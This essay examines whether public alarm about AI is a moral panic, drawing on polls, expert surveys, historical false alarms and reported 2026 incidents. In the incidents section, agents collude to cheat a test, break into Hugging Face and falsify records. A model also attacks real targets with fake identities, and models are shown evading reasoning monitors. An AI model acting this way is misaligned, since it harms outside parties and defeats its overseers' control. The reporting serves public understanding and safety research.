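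The worry is much older than today's AI companies. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, compared the danger to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He wrote in *Science* that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

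Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, answered him in the same journal that year. He wrote that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Andreessen made much the same argument in 2023 when he called the fear of a murderous AI a category error.

### Who is asking for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an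 immediate slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. First, companies were now using AI to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, a forecast that can be checked by September 2027.

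Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman had already told a podcast after the July break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax.

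*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for a law, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and he believes people can build it safely.

Amodei (2026) also thinks some earlier alarm about AI was overdone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained in January that some of the least sensible voices in 2023 and 2024 had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues count such language among their signs of a technopanic.

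### What AI researchers expect

The people who signed the letter were self-selected, so they cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers gives a better idea. One version of a question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

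Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but left out the second half of the question the researchers had been asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey itself. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert at forecasting its effects on civilisation, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check such estimates against. Small changes of wording can also change the answers greatly. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. Their median answer was 5% when asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when asked to complete the phrase "1 in X".

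Researchers also answer differently when nobody suggests extinction to them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a more recent University College London survey that used open-ended questions. The 3% in that title and the median of 5% are compatible, because the first is a share of researchers and the second is a probability. Someone who thinks disaster has a 5% chance of happening may still mention misinformation or job losses when asked what worries them.

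Prominent individuals disagree just as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" that include 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that people define the term differently. These numbers are poor measurements of the risk, but they show that many people who know the technology well do not rule out a catastrophe. That is harder to explain if the fear comes only from ignorance of how AI works.

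### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages and began working together to cheat. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that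 others could learn from their attempts. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and took part anyway.

METR also found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale as far as it could tell. In every case it saw where an agent gave a reason, the aim was to deceive the scoring software, not people. The software never ran the check that the agents were trying to pass, so the tampering was pointless.

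This is strong evidence for the first step of the argument. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks as set, but the agents pursued a passing score by other means. It also weakens Samuel's and Andreessen's replies, since the agents caused trouble regardless of whether they were alive or had a will.

The break-in is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. The agents did not try to seize power for its own sake, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. METR did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether they had behaved this way before. It could not question the main model, and it had so much material to read that it relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI says the agents compromised more of its systems after the period METR studied, so the published findings do not cover the whole incident.

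OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the system was not running at the time. If OpenAI is right, it had neglected a safeguard that would have worked. But its claim depends on agents that keep writing down what they are doing where people can read it.

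### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well several models could hack into a simulated network. Some acted against real people and organisations instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI found 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The project did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) concluded that nobody was harmed.

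Nine runs in 43 is about one in five, but that rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had set the model a hacking task, connected it to the internet and switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI acknowledged that the design of its test had partly enabled the behaviour.

The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. If it had simply been mistaken, the incident would show poor judgement more than a readiness to harm people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, tested this explanation by repeating the situation in simulations. They found that the model's reasons for thinking its targets unreal were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar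 results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls this "motivated reasoning", and also blames the company's weak security for related incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during tests. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models at work and found nothing else as serious, so such break-ins seem to be rare. But only 9.2 million of those records showed possible signs of internet access, so four in 481 million is not the rate at which Claude misbehaves when it has the chance.

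In all these cases the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, not a secret plan of their own. That is some comfort, but Wiener warned about this kind of machine, one that pursues its assigned purpose by means people did not want.

### Monitoring becomes harder

In May 2026 AISI judged that existing methods of overseeing AI largely worked well, but warned that they depended on features of current systems that might not last, such as reasoning in readable text. In December *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these features were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

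In one of their tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't catch a plan the model never writes down.

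In another test, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated computer environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this version, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs.

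These models were following instructions to escape, so the findings do not show that AI systems are trying to get away from people. The researchers also do not know how often models evade monitors in ordinary use, and the version of Mythos 5.2 they tested lacked its usual safeguards. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But the findings weaken OpenAI's reassurance about the July break-in, because a monitor that would have stopped those agents might miss their successors.

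### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species with a mind of its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case partly on how long AI will take to spread. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new tools slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences, staff have to learn new ways of working, and regulators set limits. High test scores measure progress in methods and may be a poor guide to whether a system is useful at work. If adoption takes decades, people will have time to notice problems and correct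 them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's ability from its power. They argue that a system can do great damage only if people give it access to important things, and people usually demand evidence that it is reliable first. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a system which misunderstood instructions that badly would fail at much smaller jobs long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

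Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI can be safe without perfect goals, since engineers already control unreliable machines and people by restricting their access, checking their work and installing automatic cut-offs. They prefer to strengthen such defences throughout society, much as Thierer prefers resilience to prohibition. They fear that drastic measures, such as confining AI to a few companies, would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. As Jotwell points out, their argument does not cover laws against AI's present harms.

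One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that a technology whose effects are gradual at first may still differ from earlier ones. Electricity spread slowly, but it did not help to invent better electricity. One of the main points in dispute is whether AI can help to invent better AI fast enough to set it apart from earlier technologies.

The incidents of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the remedy. After its test went wrong, AISI took ordinary security measures that required no theory of superhuman minds. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its work by October.

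But the same incidents weaken their argument from slow adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI's own test, so caution by hospitals or banks could not have prevented the break-in. An AI company adopts its own inventions almost immediately and gives them a great deal of computing power, so the delays that protect the rest of the economy do not protect anyone from an accident inside the company. They also recommend ordinary controls, including monitoring, which AISI now finds is becoming less reliable.

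### Whether the makers gain from alarm

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about their products in order to sell them, since a product that might overpower humanity sounds impressive. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement". Others suspect the companies want rules that would hold back their competitors.

Karpf raised the charge against Amodei's September essay. He granted that the concern might be genuine, but noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's own wording lends the suspicion some support, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Limiting everyone's speed would tend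 to preserve the lead of whoever was in front.

Other facts count against the charge. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued that rules should spare smaller companies, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to crush them. Companies have also given something up. OpenAI paused the training of its own models after the July break-in, according to Axios. In September Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of its employees, without waiting for its competitors to do the same, and by November it had begun working with the evaluators. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to let outsiders report its incidents.

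But these steps may not have been much of a sacrifice for the companies. The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems, so it had reason to stop training whatever it thought of the wider danger. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he is not an impartial source. Caution can also be good for business. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers.

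The companies probably have mixed motives, since they can gain from reassuring customers and regulators, as the Ethyl Corporation did, as well as from raising alarm. Self-interest can't explain why Turing and Wiener had the same worry with no AI product to sell, or why AISI, a government institute, reports that monitoring is getting harder. METR is less independent than AISI. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 for the investigation and admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies.

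Suspicion of AI's makers is most useful for deciding which of their claims need outside checking. Hugging Face and METR have both confirmed important parts of the July break-in, so people can believe it happened without trusting OpenAI. The public has much less independent evidence for Amodei's forecast of what a group of agents could do within a year, or for OpenAI's claim that its new monitor would have caught the last such group.

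## Does public alarm about AI behave like a moral panic?

The company heads and researchers who warn about AI are a tiny share of the people who worry about it. To judge whether the wider public is in a moral panic, we can compare its alarm with Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportionality and volatility. Polls and votes provide evidence on most of these, but they can't settle whether the alarm is disproportionate, which is the most important criterion.

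### Concern and consensus

Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published on the website Our World in Data. All five used random samples, and in each one more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The size of the gap depends on the question. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. In March, Quinnipiac University asked only whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good while 55% said more harm.

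Wording matters even more when the question is about human survival. In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But someone who thinks the danger remote could still be somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do. The figure was much lower when a poll of 3,008 registered voters asked a blunter question, with 27% saying AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, so most of the voters who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues above it. Americans are more worried than they were five years ago, but few act as if AI were an emergency.

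In a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and almost as many wanted it to protect workers.

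Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. The two parties were level by 2025, and in 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The political gap is wider on the fear that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this fear rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and stayed at about 45% among conservatives.

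People also worry about different things. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about jobs, including his own, and could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night.

The consensus also does not extend to the rest of the world. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. All these countries have access to much the same technology, so the differences must come partly from something else, such as how secure people feel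 in their jobs or how much they trust their governments.

### Volatility

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, though the 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The table gives the percentage of Americans who were more concerned than excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

| Age group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
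|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18 to 29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30 to 49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50 to 64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Overall concern about AI jumped in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed at about the same level since. Some age groups have moved in opposite directions over that time. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern rose from 41% in 2021 to 59% in 2023 and then fell to 47%. Among those under 30 it kept rising, and by 2026 a majority were more concerned than excited.

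Answers to other questions have changed more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. That figure had barely changed by September, despite the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings from company heads, but a question about daily life may not capture a growing fear of losing control. YouGov headlined its September poll on the risks of AI *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*.

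Concern about AI has therefore risen in bursts, as in a moral panic, but it has not collapsed afterwards. The Mods and Rockers faded from the news within a few years, and newspapers dropped the Martian broadcast within days. Concern about AI could still fade, but it has already stayed at the same level for three years, which would be unusually long for a moral panic.

### Hostility and the data centre votes

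Americans direct much of their hostility at the companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. Some activists have gone further, throwing acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalising an AI research institute in Montreal, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026).

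The heads of AI companies are unusual folk devils. Cohen's Mods and Rockers were teenagers who had little chance to answer the newspapers, whereas these executives can publish essays and lobby governments. Distrust of powerful people who stand to profit may also be reasonable, so hostility alone is weak evidence of a panic.

The clearest action against the industry came on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers that run AI. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported that month. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and listed utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

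Earlier polls had found similar reasons. In March, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Opposition was lower in other polls, at 49% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* and 28% in a Politico poll, where 37% were in favour. But RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that support in the Politico poll fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to people's energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50.

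People who change their minds over $5 a month are weighing costs rather than acting out of fear of AI. Some voters may have been expressing a general dislike of AI, which the results don't measure. But residents and engineers can check even an exaggerated complaint about electricity or water against bills and meter readings.

### Disproportionality

In 1986 the British sociologist P. A. J. Waddington argued that nobody can call a reaction disproportionate without an independent measure of the harm. He was criticising *Policing the Crisis*, a 1978 book in which Stuart Hall and colleagues treated British alarm over mugging as a moral panic. Waddington pointed out that recorded robberies had been rising, and that Hall's team had no standard for how much concern that rise deserved. He concluded that without one, "moral panic" is a polemical term rather than an analytical one.

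Cohen replied in the 2002 introduction to *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. He accepted that deciding which problems deserve more concern takes a prior commitment, for example to human rights or equality. But he thought that in many cases people could and should judge whether alarm is in proportion to the problem. If we knew that about 200 people a year win asylum with false claims, a newspaper that described the country as flooded with bogus asylum seekers would be exaggerating, whatever its readers' values.

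Cohen's reply works for AI when there is something to count. For example, a claim in September 2026 that AI had already put most Americans out of work would have been wrong, because unemployment was 4.2%. But most people who worry about jobs are making a forecast. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and today's unemployment rate can't show whether they are right.

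Loss of control is harder still, because estimates of the danger differ widely. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100, the median answer was 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another. With 8 billion people alive, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. A response that would be recklessly small if the first estimate were right could be excessive if the second were.

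The public might be both overreacting and underreacting. AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which suggests that the 27% of voters who consider extinction likely are too pessimistic. But if 5% is about right, the 94% who left AI out of their top two issues may be too relaxed. Calling the fear of losing control a moral panic assumes that the risk is small, so the label can't be used as evidence that it is.

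### Fear of what people did not grow up with

Psychologists have looked for reasons people fear new technologies whether or not they are dangerous. In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) tested whether people distrust whatever was missing from their own childhood. In November 2019 they asked 202 Americans online what was causing the decline of today's youth. They used the answers and historical complaints to draw up a list of 24 items, including novels, jazz, smartphones and single-parent families. The next month 1,500 adults, chosen to resemble the American population, ticked the items they had grown up with and those they thought were contributing to the decline of the young.

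In 2019, only 2% blamed novels and 5% blamed the radio, though both had alarmed earlier generations. By comparison, 31% blamed television, 54% smartphones and 73% social media. In general, the more recent the item, the more people blamed it, with a correlation of 0.67.

People were also more likely to blame an item they had not grown up with. Protzko and Schooler put the increase at 56%, or about nine percentage points. But part of that gap comes from differences between the items. For example, most adults grew up with radio and few with social media, which may worry them for other reasons. When the researchers allowed for such differences, the gap fell to four points, a relative increase of about a fifth. Even among people who had grown up with social media, 66% thought it was corrupting the young.

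The order of the questions made a small difference. The gap was five points among people who recalled their own childhood first and three among those who did so afterwards, although the abstract describes the effect the other way round. Protzko and Schooler suggest that remembering what they grew up with reassured people, but it could also have made them more suspicious of what they had not had. Another weakness is that the study told participants that children appeared to be in decline before asking them why.

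AI was not on the list, and the evidence on whether familiarity lowers worry about it is mixed. A CBS News (2026) poll in May found younger adults somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, perhaps because they knew it better. In Gallup's polling, however, the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share of under-30s who thought it did more harm than good rose from 27% to 47%. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users also tended to be more fearful about the future.

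This is a problem for Grady and Castro's cycle, in which fear fades once people try a technology. It is less of a problem for Protzko and Schooler, who compared individuals, because frequent users could still be calmer than other people while everyone grows more worried. Even the youngest adults in these polls were about 14 when ChatGPT appeared, so none of them grew up with it from early childhood.

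Even if unfamiliarity explains much of the fear, the fear could still be correct, because the cause of a belief does not determine whether it is true. If people would fear any new technology, safe or dangerous, then we learn little about AI from their fear and have to look at other evidence, but the danger is no less likely. Protzko and Schooler say that their results should not necessarily allay fears about any particular technology. Their list included nicotine vaporisers, which were new to most adults and do deliver an addictive drug.

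Familiarity can mislead people too. By the 1960s most American drivers had known leaded petrol all their lives, and they kept using it. Their calm was weak evidence that it was safe, just as fear among people who have never used a chatbot is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Luccioni and LaCroix on an inverted panic

Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, accept that there is a moral panic about AI but think it differs from the ones Cohen studied. In those, editors, bishops and politicians condemned a group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix say the chief executives, scientists and investors of AI companies are themselves spreading alarm about an imagined, human-like version of their own software.

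Like other critics, Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm makes AI companies' products sound powerful and supports rules that hold back competitors. They add that debate about future machines distracts from present harms, such as the strain on electricity grids, the use of artists' work without permission and invasive surveillance. They also argue that talk of "rogue" agents lets companies avoid blame. Their example is the Hugging Face break-in, in which they think OpenAI's security failures came to look like unpredictable quirks of its software.

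They are right that OpenAI was responsible. But a company can be negligent and its agents still behave in ways it did not intend, so METR's findings about the agents matter whoever is to blame.

The companies' self-interest, like unfamiliarity, may be a cause of the alarm, but that does not show that the alarm is false. Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, so Waddington's objection applies to them. They treat catastrophic risk as speculative but do not estimate it, and they would need an estimate to show that the alarm is excessive.

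Their claim about distraction is easier to test, and the evidence is mostly against it. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in which more than 10,000 people read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and politicians may have less attention to spare than the public. Still, American voters heard about rogue agents throughout the autumn of 2026 and voted on electricity bills and water.

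If the companies are using fear as marketing, it has also hurt them. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Luccioni and LaCroix could answer that the marketing is aimed at investors rather than the public, and investors have kept funding the companies.

Their most persuasive point is that the word "AI" covers chatbots, data centres, programs that model the climate and machines that do not yet exist, so a claim about one may be false of another. But this also undermines their diagnosis, because if there is no single thing called AI, there is no single panic about it. A resident who votes against a data centre, a truck driver who expects to lose his job and a researcher who fears that agents will evade their monitors may all tell a pollster that they are "very concerned about AI". One of them could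 be exaggerating while the other two are right.

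## How much a record of false alarms tells us about a new one

Polls can't show whether fear of AI is excessive, so people who call it a panic rely heavily on the record of past fears. Feifer (2018), who worked on a podcast about old fears of technology, allowed that fears about smartphones and screens might prove justified, but wrote that "the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong". How much we can learn about AI from that record depends on how people chose its cases and how closely AI resembles those cases.

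### The coffeepocalypse

A social media thread recounted how people had once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, and suggested that fear of AI was just as mistaken. Scott Alexander responded in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, calling this the "coffeepocalypse" argument. He parodied it by arguing that AI is a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He objected that people have also worried about things that did happen, and have failed to worry enough about others, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

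He adds that the fear of coffee turned out to be right. Kings and queens worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people did organise revolutions in them.

Alexander then looks for a stronger argument behind the coffee story. People who tell the story might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite past fears of overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might mean that predictions of the end of the world always fail, but warnings about overpopulation were not predictions that everyone would die, and he thinks plenty of warnings of mass death have come true. Or they might mean only that worried people can be mistaken, which hardly anyone denies.

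Someone might also cite many other panics at once. Alexander says they would then have to show that panics are more common than dangers people ignored, which he thinks nobody has done and perhaps nobody could.

His last suggestion is that the coffee story is one small piece of evidence among many. In that case, its value depends on how the speaker found it. If he had picked a past worry at random and found it groundless, he would have learned a little about worries in general, but if he went looking for a groundless worry, he only confirmed what everyone already knew, that at least one exists.

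Alexander admits that his own side also argues this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. Alexander had thought this was a useful warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible. He then noticed that it has the same form as the coffee story, since one expert's mistake about physics is almost no evidence about AI.

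He is right about single examples but too pessimistic about counting past alarms. Researchers had already counted alarms about health and the environment, though not about technology in general.

### A better version of the argument

A sound argument from the record would start with a rule for choosing cases, such as including every twentieth-century alarm about a new technology that reached the front page of a national newspaper. A researcher would set the rule before checking how the cases turned out, then calculate the share of alarms that were right. That share would be the base rate, and specific evidence about AI could justify a higher or lower estimate for AI.

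The best defence of this method is that people are poor judges of how convincing a frightening argument should be. Parents who feared crime serials were sincerely persuaded by anecdotes, a doctor's study and a plausible story about imitation. People who fear AI are sincerely persuaded too. If most earlier arguments that felt this convincing were wrong, feeling convinced is weaker evidence than it seems. Similarly, someone planning a new kitchen will usually get a better estimate by asking how long her neighbours' kitchens took than by adding up the steps in her own plan, because the plan leaves out delays she hasn't thought of.

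In *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*, the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth lend this version some support, at least for the large economic fears they study. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten proposed narrower rules, including that most threats come to nothing when the people who publicise them stand to gain from being believed. Such a rule at least gives a reason why past cases should resemble the new one, but the commenters gave no count of cases to support it.

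### Counting the false alarms

Critics of precaution often say it leads governments to regulate harmless things. The most ambitious count of such false alarms is Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as such a mistake. Most came from a few books, several of them by writers sceptical of health scares.

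A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists were at least 67% sure that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
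| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that it does not do so in people. In another of the four cases, American regulators held back the irradiation of food for years, although it proved safe for consumers. The other two alarms were about disease rather than technology. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return in force, and in 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole country against a flu that never came.

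The figure of four in 88 doesn't measure the share of all alarms that are false. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it did harm because frightened parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children. Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine. They also leave out every case with unsettled evidence, though some of those fears were probably groundless.

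Even the 28 real risks are open to dispute. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox responded to an earlier version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He objected that its criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. The flavouring monosodium glutamate is also among the 28, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts.

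Hansen and Tickner's study of 88 supposed false alarms shows that lists of such cases are unreliable. The cases came from people who were looking for mistakes, yet they included acid rain and passive smoking, which were real dangers. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored, but their study can't support that comparison because they did not count ignored dangers in the same way.

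A smaller study gives something closer to a base rate. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a 2004 book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, Mazur examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had picked them in the 1970s, before anyone knew how many of the warnings would turn out to be justified. With about 30 more years of evidence, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not. If the 31 cases were a random sample of such alarms, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be from about 41% to 74%.

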